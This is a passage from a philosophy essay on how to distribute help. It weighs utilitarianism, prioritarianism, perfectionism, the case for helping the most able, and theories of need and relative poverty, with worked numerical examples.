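3. *Change one person's fruit at a time.* If Joel has a coconut regardless, only Iris's good is at stake. By the Pareto principle, her apple is then as good overall as a 60 per cent chance of her banana, which makes it worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Joel's strawberry, with a coconut for Iris, is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
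4. *Compare two coin tosses.* In the "together" toss, heads gives Iris her apple and Joel his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Iris her apple and Joel a coconut, and tails gives Joel his strawberry and Iris a coconut. Each person has the same chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good.
5. *Do the sum.* The apart toss is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.35. The together toss must also be worth 0.35. Its tails side is worth 0, so its heads side is worth 0.7, which is 0.3 plus 0.4.

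So the value of the outcome is the sum of its value to each person. Without the assumption in step 2, the sum might give Iris and Joel unequal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule that out with a principle of impartiality, under which swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

Egalitarians will object to step 4, because the apart toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better. Prioritarians can accept step 4 but may object to step 3. Getting an apple for certain spares Iris the risk of a coconut, and they may think this matters morally even if the gamble is just as good for her.

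The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's numbers come from comparing gambles and might not measure well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, for example, two people at 5 and 5 would have more total utility than two people at 10 and 0, although their total well-being is the same. Adding up utilities would then be a form of prioritarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but think the theorem still matters because it connects our attitude to inequality between people with our attitude to risk within one life. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if an even chance of doubling or losing all her well-being is exactly as good for Iris as keeping what she has, and to prioritarianism if keeping what she has is better for her. They cite the philosopher John Broome, who notes that neutrality about such a gamble looks implausible at first.

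Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen's complaint, which she calls "a semantic storm in a teacup", by questioning what "twice as much well-being" could mean. One box can be twice as big as another in height, in the area of a side or in volume, so the claim is unsettled until someone picks a measure. She thinks the meaning of "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to settle it.

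Her defence also creates a problem for prioritarians. If gambles define the units, the size of each gain already reflects how much avoiding a bad outcome matters to a person, so priority has to be an extra weight. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that the ordinary intuition in favour of the worse off doesn't support that extra weight. Prioritarians can use another measure. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health. But this assumes that well-being simply adds up over time, so it isn't neutral either.

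### Gambles that are better for everyone

Many prioritarians accept that a prospect is better for someone when her expected well-being is higher. They then have to reject some gambles that improve everyone's prospects. Suppose 1,000 patients are at well-being level 36, and an operation would give each of them an independent, even chance of ending up at 81 or at 4. The operation would raise each patient's expected level to 42.5. But a prioritarian who values each outcome by the square root of the patient's level would score the operation at 5.5 per patient, the average of 9 and 2, and leaving the patients alone at 6. This prioritarian would have to forbid the operation, even if every patient asked for it.

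There is a decent reply to this. About 500 people will end up at 4, and they will be real people with very bad lives. Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, devised a harder case in which everyone shares the same luck:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble: first person | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Gamble: second person | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Sure thing: first person | 36 | 36 | 36 |
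| Sure thing: second person | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The gamble gives both people better prospects, has the larger expected total and is certain to leave them equal. With square roots as the priority function, the gamble scores 12 and the sure thing 13, so the prioritarian chooses the option that gives each person worse prospects and leaves them unequal. Ord shows how to build such a case for any priority function. For logarithms, he replaces 4, 36, 49 and 100 with 1, 4, 8 and 16. This happens because a function that gives extra weight to people who are worse off also gives extra weight to outcomes in which everyone is worse off.

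Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, quotes two prioritarians, Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, who see no reason to mind the inequality, since prioritarians never cared about equality for its own sake. Alexandrie thinks this is too quick, because utilitarians could likewise dismiss every complaint about unequal outcomes by saying that they don't care about distribution. A better defence is that if the coin lands heads, both people end up at 4, and refusing to risk that on their behalf isn't obviously wrong.

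Another reply is to give priority according to people's prospects instead of their final levels. The gamble then scores twice the square root of 52, about 14.4, and wins. But this version has trouble when choices come one after another. For example, a test will show that one of two patients is at 25 and the other at 36, and each is equally likely to be the sicker one. A doctor can then give 11 units to the sicker patient, leaving both at 36, or 12 to the healthier one, leaving them at 25 and 48. Before the test, both patients have better prospects under a plan to help the healthier one, because it gives each an expected level of 36.5 instead of 36. Yet once the results are in, a prioritarian who uses square roots will help the sicker one.

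Alexandrie shows that a third version avoids Ord's counterexample. For each possible outcome, it finds the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then it averages those levels across the possibilities. In Ord's case, this version favors the gamble, which scores 52. The sure thing scores about 42, because 36 and 49 are together as good as 42.25 each. This version would still forbid the operation on the 1,000 patients, which scores about 30, compared with 36 for not operating. It also makes the value of taking a risk for one person depend on how unaffected people are doing. Parfit meant his comparison with people at high altitude to rule out that kind of dependence, though Alexandrie doesn't consider ruling it out under risk a core part of prioritarianism.

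Huemer (2012) argues in *Against Equality and Priority* that equal benefits should count equally, and his argument doesn't appeal to risk. His example starts with a million people at level 10. Raising them to 10.1 and adding another million whose lives are just worth living, at 0.1, is better for everyone, if such a life is better for the person than no life at all. The original world is better than one with two million people at 4.9, because it has a higher average, a higher total and no more inequality. It follows that a world with a million people at 10.1 and a million at 0.1 is better than one with two million at 4.9, despite the inequality. Prioritarians can deny that adding lives at 0.1 improves anything, or that the original world is better than the one with two million at 4.9. Both denials depend on contested views about population size, which makes this a weaker argument than Ord's.

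### Small stakes and large ones

Parfit said we must use our judgement to decide how much priority to give the worse off. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) show that modest judgements about small differences can lead to extreme ones about large differences. Suppose you would rather keep two people equal than let one lose 0.9 units of well-being so that the other could gain 1. If you are a prioritarian and would choose this way at every level of well-being, you must also refuse to let half of a population lose 8 units each, however much the other half would gain. If a unit is a year of very happy life, you would have to deny half the people a million extra years each to spare the other half a loss of eight years each.

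The reason is easier to see if your preference is slightly stronger, so that you would refuse even when the loss is only 0.5. Then the unit between 101 and 102 must matter less than the half-unit between 100.5 and 101, which matters at most half as much as the whole unit between 100 and 101. Each further unit therefore matters less than half as much as the one before. Amounts that shrink this quickly have a finite sum, so all the gains above 100, however large, matter less in total than a small loss just below 100.

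It would help a prioritarian only a little to stop caring about small differences once people are very well off. If you would refuse to trade a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1 at levels up to 100, you must still prefer everyone at 75 to half the people at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

The functions in the previous section avoid the dilemma at small stakes because they give little weight to small inequalities. The only one strong enough to favor the city for Nagel's family is −1/*w*. If two people are both at 100, it allows one to gain a unit as long as the other loses no more than about 0.98. But if both are at 20 and one would fall to 10, no gain to the other can make up for the loss.

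Egalitarian views do no better. A popular egalitarian formula ranks people from best off to worst off and gives more weight to those lower down. Nebel and Stefánsson apply it to 10,000 people and assume that, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, a loss of 0.9 to the lower one sometimes outweighs a gain of 1 to the higher one. Each person's weight is then at most nine-tenths of the weight of the person just below, so after thousands of steps the people at the top have almost no weight. On this formula, keeping everyone equal is better than letting half of them lose 2 units each while the other half gain more than 10 to the power of 229 units each.

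One response is to distrust intuitions about units of well-being. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that prioritarians have no other basis for choosing a degree of priority. The best option is probably to give up the small-stakes preference, since few real decisions depend on a tenth of a unit. That moves prioritarians closer to utilitarians, at least when the stakes are small. Utilitarians have a version of the same problem with money, because they explain why unequal wealth is bad by saying that extra money benefits people less the more they have. For that to make even slight inequalities in wealth look bad, a large fortune has to benefit its owner implausibly little.

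### One person or many

Rawls popularized the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because they get both themselves. When one person bears the loss and another gets the gain, the gain doesn't compensate the person who lost.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, make this complaint against prioritarians too. They imagine a young adult who has an equal chance of developing a slight or a very severe impairment, and who must choose now which one to be treated for. Suppose the slight impairment would leave her at 70 units and the severe one at 20, and each treatment would add 15 units if she needed it. Both treatments have the same expected benefit for her, so a stranger choosing on her behalf may choose either. Now suppose there are many people, and we know that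 half will develop each impairment. Most of us would treat the severe cases. A utilitarian is indifferent in both situations. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's level gives the treatment for the severe impairment about 1.7 times as much weight in both. Neither theory explains why our judgement changes when there is more than one person.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a stranger case about a single person. You have lost your memory, and there is a 55 per cent chance that your life until now has been happy. You must choose between getting a cake only if it has been happy and getting one only if it has been miserable. You should obviously choose the better odds, but anyone who gives a benefit in a miserable life more than about 1.2 times the weight of the same benefit in a happy one would choose the less likely cake for you.

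Parfit's *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) and Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) both reject the case against prioritarianism. Prioritarians can insist that a very bad outcome deserves extra weight even when only one person is involved. Or they can say that their theory ranks outcomes, and that a stranger acting for one young adult also has reason to respect what she would choose for herself. The second reply seems better, though it means the priority formula alone can't settle what to do.

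Utilitarians can answer part of Rawls's complaint by considering each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Sending ambulances where they save the most lives gives each person the best chance of survival, so nobody is sacrificed for others when the town adopts that policy. This answer doesn't cover Nagel's disabled child, who never had a chance of being the healthy one. A utilitarian can tell him only that his sibling's gain is just as real as his loss and is larger.

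### People who gain too much or too little

Felicity, with her gelato, is a very mild case of the "utility monster" that Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gets far more well-being from any resource than other people lose by giving it up, so utilitarians apparently have to give it everything.

How much the monster gets depends on how fast its returns diminish. Suppose it is one of a million people sharing a fixed income, and it gets 1,000 times as much well-being as anyone else would from the same amount. If well-being follows the logarithm of income, maximizing total well-being gives the monster about 0.1 per cent of the money. If well-being follows the square root, the monster gets about half. It would get nearly everything only if its capacity for well-being were far beyond anything we know, and our intuitions about such a creature may not be reliable.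 Nebel, in an online comment, adds that Harsanyi's premises don't guarantee that monsters are possible, because they don't imply that utility can rise without limit. Prioritarians who use square roots or logarithms face the same problem, since a large enough gain to the monster would outweigh other people's losses on their view too.

Sen's objection, from *On Economic Inequality* (1973), is more serious because it doesn't depend on an imaginary creature. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much well-being as someone else from any given income. Suppose the two share 100 units of income, and well-being is the square root of income for the disabled person and twice the square root for the other.

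| Income (disabled person / other person) | Disabled person's well-being | Other person's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

The first division has the largest total well-being, so maximizing the total gives less money to the person who would be worse off even with an equal share. Giving moderate priority to the worse off doesn't fully reverse this. A prioritarian who adds up the logarithms of well-being would split the income equally, and even one who adds up −1/*w* would give the disabled person only about 61.

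A utilitarian can reply that disability rarely works as it does in Sen's example, and that it often creates extra costs, which make money more useful to the person. Suppose equipment and care cost 30 units of income, and the two people benefit equally from what is left. Then maximizing the total benefit, the rule that looked cruel in Sen's example, gives the disabled person 65 units and the other person 35.

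Some people, though, gain less from each pound however it is spent. A utilitarian could still refuse to give them lower priority by judging rules instead of single acts. Woodard describes this kind of theory, on which an act is right if the best set of rules permits it. Officials can't measure how well each person turns money into well-being, and a rule letting them guess would probably lead to prejudice and fear. That is a good reason not to give welfare offices this power, but it doesn't apply to a parent who knows both children well and can see which would gain less.

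## The case for helping the most able

So far, Cleo doesn't get the place on the programme under any rule that counts gains. She starts at 90 and would gain 5, so utilitarians would choose Ben, and prioritarians would choose Ben or Ana. People who would choose someone like Cleo usually do so for her talent, which her 90 units of well-being don't measure. Suppose she is a gifted engineer and the most able of the three.

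Two arguments favour helping the most able, and people often confuse them. One is that excellence is good in itself, so a great proof or symphony makes the world better whether or not it makes anyone happier. The other is that able people produce things that benefit everybody, including the worst off. A deep theorem that nobody ever applies counts almost only under the first argument, and a slightly cheaper water pump almost only under the second.

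### Excellence as an end in itself

Philosophers call the first idea perfectionism. Friedrich Nietzsche stated an extreme version of it in *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874). He argues that for an individual life to have the highest value, a person has to live for humanity's "rarest and most valuable exemplars" instead of for most people. He expects readers to find it absurd that one person should exist for another's sake. He replies that the same readers would accept living for as many people as possible, and that it is no less absurd to let numbers settle a question about value. He compares humanity to a plant or animal species, whose goal he thinks lies in its few higher specimens and not in the well-being of the mass.

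In *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista* (2022), a translation of a 2007 essay, the philosopher Thomas Hurka finds in such passages a principle he calls maximax, in contrast to Rawls's maximin. Under this principle, a society should raise the excellence of its few best members as high as possible and give no value to anyone else's achievements.

Maximax can favour concentrating help on one person even when everyone is equally talented. Suppose ten equally gifted violin students share 10,000 hours of teaching, and each one's skill is the square root of the hours she gets. If they split the hours evenly, each reaches about 32. If one student gets all the hours, she reaches 100 and the others stay at zero. The total falls from about 316 to 100, but the best player is about three times as good, so maximax favours picking a student at random and teaching nobody else. Hurka draws the same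 conclusion about societies, and calls the principle extremely radical.

He also finds a real, if disturbing, appeal in the idea that a society should maximise the excellence of its most excellent members, even though nobody thinks it should maximise the happiness of its happiest. We remember a period of music for its few great composers, and we don't think less of it because it also had hundreds of dull ones.

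Hurka has also examined a milder "single-peak" view that keeps some of this appeal. It holds that the first achievement of some excellence is worth more than any later one, so the first ascent of Everest matters more than the thousandth, and the first proof of a theorem more than a student's reconstruction of it. A funder who held this view would back whoever was closest to doing something new, and might pass over a brilliant performer of familiar pieces.

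Another way to soften maximax is to count everyone's excellence but give great achievements disproportionate weight. If a work's value were the square of its quality, one work at 90 would be worth nine works at 30, instead of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, this approach is vastly more plausible than a view that gives most people's lives no weight. Nagel, who thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, took a similar position in 1991. He argued that fostering the best things is as important as spreading what is merely good enough, and that no sound egalitarianism would let haute cuisine, haute couture and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. His examples make it easy to confuse protecting talent with protecting wealth, because they depend on rich customers as well as able cooks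 and tailors.

Perfectionists don't have to favour the top. One who added up the violin students' skill would share the hours equally, because that gives a total of 316 rather than 100. Spinoza thought the most important excellences, such as understanding, don't put people in competition, so one person's progress may help other people's.

### The dispute over Nietzsche

Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche believed in maximax. Donald Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, argues that Hurka's evidence doesn't show that he did. *Schopenhauer as Educator* is an early work, and Nietzsche based its argument on a metaphysical goal for nature that he later gave up. He also asked readers to promote the philosopher, the artist and the saint "within us and without us", which meant improving themselves as well as helping great people. Hurka also cites a later passage, from *Beyond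 Good and Evil*, in which a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people for its sake. Rutherford reads this as a description of how aristocrats see the world, not as advice to everybody else.

He adds that maximax would be a strange theory for Nietzsche in particular. Nietzsche attacked moralities that require people to give up their own good for others, and maximax would require nearly everyone to do so. Nietzsche also thought that people create values rather than find them in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* gives an intermediate reading, in which Nietzsche was a kind of perfectionist but didn't believe in objective values.

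Some interpreters read Nietzsche as much friendlier to ordinary people. James Conant, for example, thinks that for Nietzsche the great exemplars matter because they inspire everyone to live better. Hurka replies that Conant cuts off the key sentence just before Nietzsche dismisses the majority as the least valuable exemplars. Hurka is surely right, at least about that sentence.

In *Consecration to Culture*, Andrew Huddleston (2014) accepts that Nietzsche was an elitist but denies that he wanted most people to lose out. On this reading, people flourish by contributing to a great culture, so a serf who worked on Chartres cathedral had a better life than a comfortable modern person who contributes to nothing. Huddleston also doubts that Nietzsche saw culture as something to maximise, so that 500 more great composers would make the world 500 times better.

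If Nietzsche, as Huddleston reads him, is right about flourishing, Ana gives up nothing important when she lets Cleo have the place, because supporting great work is the best life open to her. Cleo has a self-interested reason to believe this. Ana is at 10, perhaps because she is ill or hungry, and it is hard to accept that carrying stones for a cathedral would make up for that. Huddleston mainly aims to explain Nietzsche's view, not to defend it.

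Whoever is right about Nietzsche, the objection to maximax is that it gives no weight to people outside the top few. It would favour leaving a million children untaught if that made the world's best violinist very slightly better. The milder views avoid this problem, and only they are worth taking seriously when deciding how to spend money.

### Giving excellence some weight

Even someone who thinks perfectionism is probably false, and gives it one chance in ten of being true, has some reason to favour projects that would promote excellence and also do well by ordinary standards. A worldwide search for talent is a good candidate. Children with the gifts of an Einstein or a Beethoven are presumably born in poor places as well as rich ones, and many of them never see a laboratory or a piano. Finding and teaching them would promote excellence and improve the lives of some people who are badly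 off. A grant to an opera house that already fills its seats would probably do less on both counts.

The effect of a small credence in perfectionism depends on how the value of excellence compares with the value of well-being. Suppose a health programme would produce 100 units of well-being and a talent search at the same cost would produce 95. If there is a one in ten chance that excellence matters in addition to well-being, the search has the higher expected value when its contribution to excellence would be worth more than 50 units. If the search produced only 50 units of well-being, that contribution would have to be worth more than 500. A small credence in perfectionism can therefore decide between programmes that produce similar amounts of well-being. When the gap is large, it can favour the search only if the funder also places a very high value on excellence, and the funder would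 then be allocating most of the budget according to a theory they think is probably false.

Funders also have no agreed way to convert the value of a symphony into units of well-being. Any number they pick is a guess, so they might reasonably reserve a small fixed share of the budget for talent instead.

### Rawls on public money

A government that spends money on excellence has to tax people who may not care for it. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, rejects perfectionism as a principle of justice largely for this reason. He accepts that some work is better than other work and that people can often see this, but he asks whether people behind the veil of ignorance would let a standard of excellence decide their rights and shares.

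He thinks they would refuse. They know they may turn out to have a religion or other commitment that they can't put at risk, and they don't know whether the official standard of excellence will favour it. They also share no standard of excellence. A person who agreed to maximise excellence might find that the state regarded her way of life as worthless and restricted it for the sake of art or science.

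Rawls also worries that equal rights would depend on how quickly the returns to talent diminish. Maximizing the plain sum of skill gives the violin students equal hours only because each extra hour adds less than the one before. If skill rose with the square of the hours, giving them all to one student would produce ten times as much skill as sharing them equally. Rawls sees little reason to think the returns to cultivating very talented people diminish, and he thinks they may stay constant or grow. In that case a perfectionist who wanted the largest sum would favour very unequal rights.

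His last reason is that standards of excellence are vague outside a particular art or science. People who apply them to public questions tend to bring in their own tastes and the prejudices of their class.

A perfectionist can answer that the veil of ignorance settles the matter in advance, because people behind it choose so as to protect their own aims, whatever those are, and give excellence no independent weight. Rawls accepts that they would choose differently if they already recognised a duty to advance knowledge and the arts, so his argument can't persuade someone who believes there is such a duty. He also admits that a view that gives excellence moderate weight and balances it against other principles is "not easy to argue against". His remaining objection to such views is mainly that they are too vague to govern public institutions, which is a weaker objection.

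Rawls lets enthusiasts pay for the arts and sciences, and lets citizens agree to tax themselves to support them. But he won't let a government subsidise opera or universities merely because they are intrinsically valuable, if this imposes a significant cost on people who get nothing comparable in return. He does allow taxes for these purposes if the spending supports equal liberty and advances the long-term interests of the least advantaged. Rawls could therefore accept a public scholarship for Cleo because her work would help Ana.

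### Helping the able for everyone's sake

In *The Talented Tenth* (1903), the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois argued that education should begin with the most able tenth of black Americans, who could then guide the rest. He believed that "exceptional men" would save black Americans, as he thought they save every people. He also wrote that setting up ordinary schools and trade schools without first giving the best teachers a higher education was "simply throwing your money to the winds". One well-trained teacher can teach hundreds of pupils over a career, so paying for her college place may do more for poor children than spending the same money on them directly.

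Du Bois wanted to help the most able members of a badly treated group in order to benefit the whole group. Most of these able members were badly off by the standards of white America, so his proposal would not have directed help to the people at the top of American society.

*A Case for Raising the Elites*, an online essay, makes a more general version of the argument. It starts from a well-known cartoon of people of different heights trying to watch a baseball game over a fence. In the fair version, the shortest person gets the most boxes to stand on. The essay replaces the fence with an apple tree whose low fruit has gone. Only the tallest person can reach the remaining apples, so the essay argues that she should get the boxes, and everyone will have more to eat. It specifies that this is a case for giving boxes to the tall, not for giving apples to people who already have plenty.

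The two pictures suit different kinds of help. If Ana needs a wheelchair, giving it to someone tall does nothing for her. But helping a researcher may be the only way to help her if she needs a cure that nobody has discovered. The apple tree picture also depends on the tall person sharing the apples, and they might keep them.

### How large the spillover has to be

Suppose the place still gives Cleo 5 units, and her work then gives Ana and Ben *s* units each. Ben would gain 8 units from the place and Ana would gain 4, with no effect on anyone else. On the plain sum, Cleo is the best choice if the total gain of 5 + 2*s* exceeds Ben's 8, so *s* must be more than 1.5. Under logarithms, her main rival is Ana. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying levels, so Cleo is the best choice if (10 + *s*) × (40 + *s*) × 95 exceeds 14 × 40 × 90, which requires *s* to be above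 about 2.5. The table gives the result for every version of priority discussed so far.

| How well-being counts | Best choice with no spillover | Cleo is best once *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Ben | 1.5 |
| Square root | Ben | 1.5 |
| Logarithm | Ana | 2.5 |
| −1/*w* | Ana | 3.5 |
| Maximin | Ana | 4 |

Prioritarians, and even people who follow maximin, can therefore choose to help the most able person even though they care most about the worst off. If prioritarians weight well-being by square roots, their threshold is almost exactly the same as a utilitarian's, because the extra weight on what Ana receives makes up for the low weight on Cleo's own 5 units.

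Real spillovers often reach far more than two people. If Cleo's design would slightly benefit a million people, a gain of about three millionths of a unit each is enough to favor helping Cleo on the plain sum. Maximin still requires Ana to gain more than 4 units. People who refuse to add up tiny benefits against a serious claim will also side with Ana. They can support research that might cure a terrible disease, since each patient would gain a great deal, but they have much less reason to support research that would make a million phones a little faster.

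### Would it have happened anyway?

The *s* in the table is the difference that helping Cleo makes to Ana and Ben, which may be much smaller than the benefit of what she produces. Suppose her design would be worth 10 units to each of them. She has a 50 per cent chance of finishing it without the place and an 80 per cent chance with it, and if she fails there is an even chance that another engineer will produce the same thing. The place then raises the chance that the design exists by only 15 percentage points, from 75 to 90 per cent. The expected value of *s* is therefore 1.5 units, which brings Cleo level with Ben on the plain sum, whereas an *s* of 10 would make her the best choice on every line of the table.

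In science, there are many cases where somebody else was close behind. The essay about apples uses Darwin to show how much depends on a few people, and claims that one potential Darwin is almost certainly worth more than ten potential average biology professors. A reader pointed out in a comment that Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently at about the same time, and claimed that Darwin stopped procrastinating and published only because he learned that Wallace was about to. Without Darwin, then, someone would still have published the basic idea, though perhaps with less evidence.

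A leader's work still has value when a rival is some years behind, because people benefit from it sooner. If the design is worth 1 unit a year to each of Ana and Ben, and the rival would have finished two years later, Cleo's work is worth 2 units to each of them, however long they use it. That is enough to justify helping Cleo for a utilitarian, but not for a prioritarian who uses logarithms. The objection that someone else would have done the work is weaker in the arts. Nobody else would have written Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, so a perfectionist has more reason to consider Beethoven irreplaceable than someone who values only useful discoveries has to consider Darwin irreplaceable.

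Able people are also more likely than others to get help elsewhere. If another funder would take Cleo next month, giving her the place adds nothing to her work and deprives Ana of 4 units. Selective schools can have the same problem. The case for helping the able is therefore strongest for those nobody has noticed, such as a talented girl in a village without a secondary school. If she is also badly off, the arguments from spillovers and from priority both support helping her.

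### Whether the able share the benefits

Du Bois came to doubt part of his own argument. In a 1948 address to Sigma Pi Phi, a fraternity of successful black men, he said he had assumed that the educated would use their talents for everybody's benefit. He had expected knowledge to make people willing to sacrifice automatically, and had not seen that selfishness comes more naturally. Joy James argues in *Talented Tenth Recalled* that Du Bois, the greatest promoter of leadership by a black elite, became its most severe critic and turned to the role black workers could play in winning social justice.

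His change of mind bears on whether to help Cleo. She might use her training to design something Ana can afford, or she might take a job making luxury cars. If she designs weapons, *s* could be negative. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing people who have shown that they care about others, or by paying for particular work, such as research on a disease of the poor, rather than for talent in general.

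It also matters a great deal who gets the benefits. Suppose Cleo's work helps Ben but never reaches Ana. On the plain sum, she still wins once Ben gains more than 3 units. With logarithms, he has to gain more than 13. With −1/*w*, no gain to Ben could be large enough, and the place goes to Ana. So a prioritarian needs to know how much benefit reaches people at the bottom, and an average figure for the whole population won't do. (Whether growth and invention do reach them is a question for evidence, and a later section takes it up.)

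### Lives in rich countries

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead applied the argument from spillovers to saving lives. The thesis concerns effects that may last for millions of years. He suggested that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller knock-on effects than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He therefore found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal.

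The claim drew heavy criticism, notably from the philosopher Émile Torres, who objected that many countries are poor partly because of Western colonialism, so Beckstead's reasoning would give people lower priority because of a disadvantage that others imposed on their countries. Beckstead was comparing the effects of saving people, not their worth, but someone who dies because a donor accepted his argument has little reason to care about that distinction.

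The argument is also weaker in practice, because other things are seldom equal. Saving a life usually costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one. If it costs 100 times as much, a donor who accepts Beckstead's reasoning should still give to the poor country unless the knock-on effects make saving a life in the rich country more than 100 times as valuable.

Living in a rich country does not make someone able. Most people there never invent anything, and a worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one often becomes much more productive without any change in ability, which suggests that much of the difference in productivity comes from the place and not the person. Someone who wants more innovation therefore has a reason to train able people in poor countries or help them move, and much less reason to save lives in rich countries first. The Seattle dialysis committee made a similar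 mistake when its members treated prosperity as a sign of social worth, and that mistake does far more harm in deciding who lives than in deciding who gets a scholarship.

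## In what sense need is relative

Everyone who asks for help can say they need it. Ana, who may be hungry, needs the place on the programme to get enough to eat, and Cleo needs it to finish her design. We can't choose between them by helping the neediest until we know whether these are needs in the same sense.

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". If someone says Mary needs a hat, we can ask what for, and the answer may be that she burns in the sun. On this view, a need matters only as much as its purpose does. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. Barry accepted that in some core cases, such as health, everybody knows roughly what purpose the speaker means. He still thought the only interesting questions were about purposes, so need deserved no special place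 in political argument.

David Wiggins replied that "need" has a second sense, in which the meaning of the word fixes the purpose. People need something in this sense, which he called categorical, when they must have it to avoid harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a baby who needs a clean nappy. Asking "what for?" would be bizarre, since anyone who knows what babies and nappies are knows the answer.

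McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, similarly distinguishes a musician, who needs to practise only because she wants to play, from a plant, which needs sunlight although it has no goals. Barry could correctly answer that the plant needs sunlight to survive, so his formula still fits. But this does little to weaken Wiggins's view, because the purposes are so different. If Cleo gave up her design, she would no longer need the place, but Ana can't decide to stop needing food.

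Distributing help by categorical need differs from giving priority to people whose lives are going badly. Arneson would give Dolores a holiday in the Alps before treating Felicity's broken leg, because Dolores is so much worse off. Someone who distributes by need would treat the leg, because Felicity needs a doctor and nobody needs a holiday in the Alps. Most people would probably treat the leg too.

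The philosopher James Griffin thought needs shouldn't always come first. He imagined a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment serves a need, health, while the extension serves only an aim peculiar to scholars, yet it would be odd to insist that they take the equipment. Griffin is right about the scholars, who are choosing between two benefits to themselves, but his example is less relevant to a donor choosing between their library and a clinic for other people.

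It can also be hard to tell who is in need. McLeod argues that people don't feel needs directly, though they often feel the symptoms. A medicine can make a man thirsty when he doesn't need water, and someone with a stomach injury may be desperate to drink when drinking would harm her. A person short of vitamin D may notice nothing until the deficiency has done damage. So a funder can't find the neediest people just by asking who feels most deprived.

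### Needs and the things that satisfy them

Wiggins's definition leaves open what counts as harm. David Miller answers that people are harmed if they can't live a minimally decent life in the society they belong to. Miller distinguishes basic needs, such as food, which are conditions for a decent life anywhere, from societal needs, which are the further things a decent life requires in a particular society. Literacy is a societal need wherever technology is advanced. A farmer who can't read may manage well in a village where nobody writes anything down, but in a modern city he couldn't follow the instructions on a bottle of medicine.

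Other philosophers prefer to say that needs are the same everywhere and only their *satisfiers*, the particular things that meet them, differ. Everyone needs protection from threats to their health, but sensible precautions in the Arctic are different from those in a place full of mosquitoes. On this view, the farmer who moves to the city has the same needs as before, such as looking after his health and dealing with his neighbours, but now he has to be able to read to meet them.

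Under either description, somebody has to pay for the reading lessons. The two descriptions differ more when we compare people in different countries. Miller would say that living in the city has given the farmer a need that his cousin in the village doesn't have. On the other view, both men have the same needs, but the cousin's cost less to meet.

The philosopher Kate Soper's review *A Theory of Human Need* describes a dilemma in talking about universal needs. A very general list of needs doesn't tell a government what to do. A more detailed list is more useful, but its writers risk mistaking their own culture's idea of a good life for an objective need. Soper credits Len Doyal and Ian Gough, whose book she is reviewing, with facing this dilemma directly. They start with only two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to deliberate and choose, and then use social science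 to work out what these require, including clean water, security in childhood and safe birth control. Few people would object to "health" as a need, but it gives a ministry little guidance. A ministry can provide safe birth control, but in some places many people would deny that it is a need.

### Townsend and Sen on poverty

In the 1980s, the sociologist Peter Townsend and the economist Amartya Sen argued over similar questions about poverty in rich countries. A survey of York in 1951 had found less than 3 per cent of the working-class population in poverty, compared with 31 per cent in 1936 by the same standard. That standard was based on nutritional and other basic requirements, and Townsend thought it was far too low for post-war Britain. He used a line 40 per cent above the basic rate of state assistance, plus rent, and counted one in seven Britons as poor in 1960.

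Townsend argued that the idea of absolute need makes no sense. He wrote that the "necessities of life are not fixed", because a society keeps adding to them as its products and expectations change. He thought that, without a better criterion, what counts as enough should rise and fall with average real income.

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, agreed that the old standard had produced false comfort but thought Townsend had confused two pairs of ideas. One pair was absolute need and fixed need. A need can change over time without depending on how much other people have, as when a new disease arrives and people need a new drug.

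Having less than other people can also leave you unable to do something. Sen took his example from Adam Smith, who observed that custom had made leather shoes a necessity in eighteenth-century England, where even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to go out without them. Smith added that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, while a European day-labourer of his own time needed a linen shirt. The labourer needed to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than his neighbours, and Sen calls that an absolute achievement.

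Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in terms of *capabilities*, the things a person is able to do or be, but often relative in terms of the goods needed for them. A bicycle is a good, and being able to get about is a capability. A disabled person may own a bicycle and still be unable to get about. A cheerful person may be happy without getting about, but Sen denies that her happiness gives her a high standard of living.

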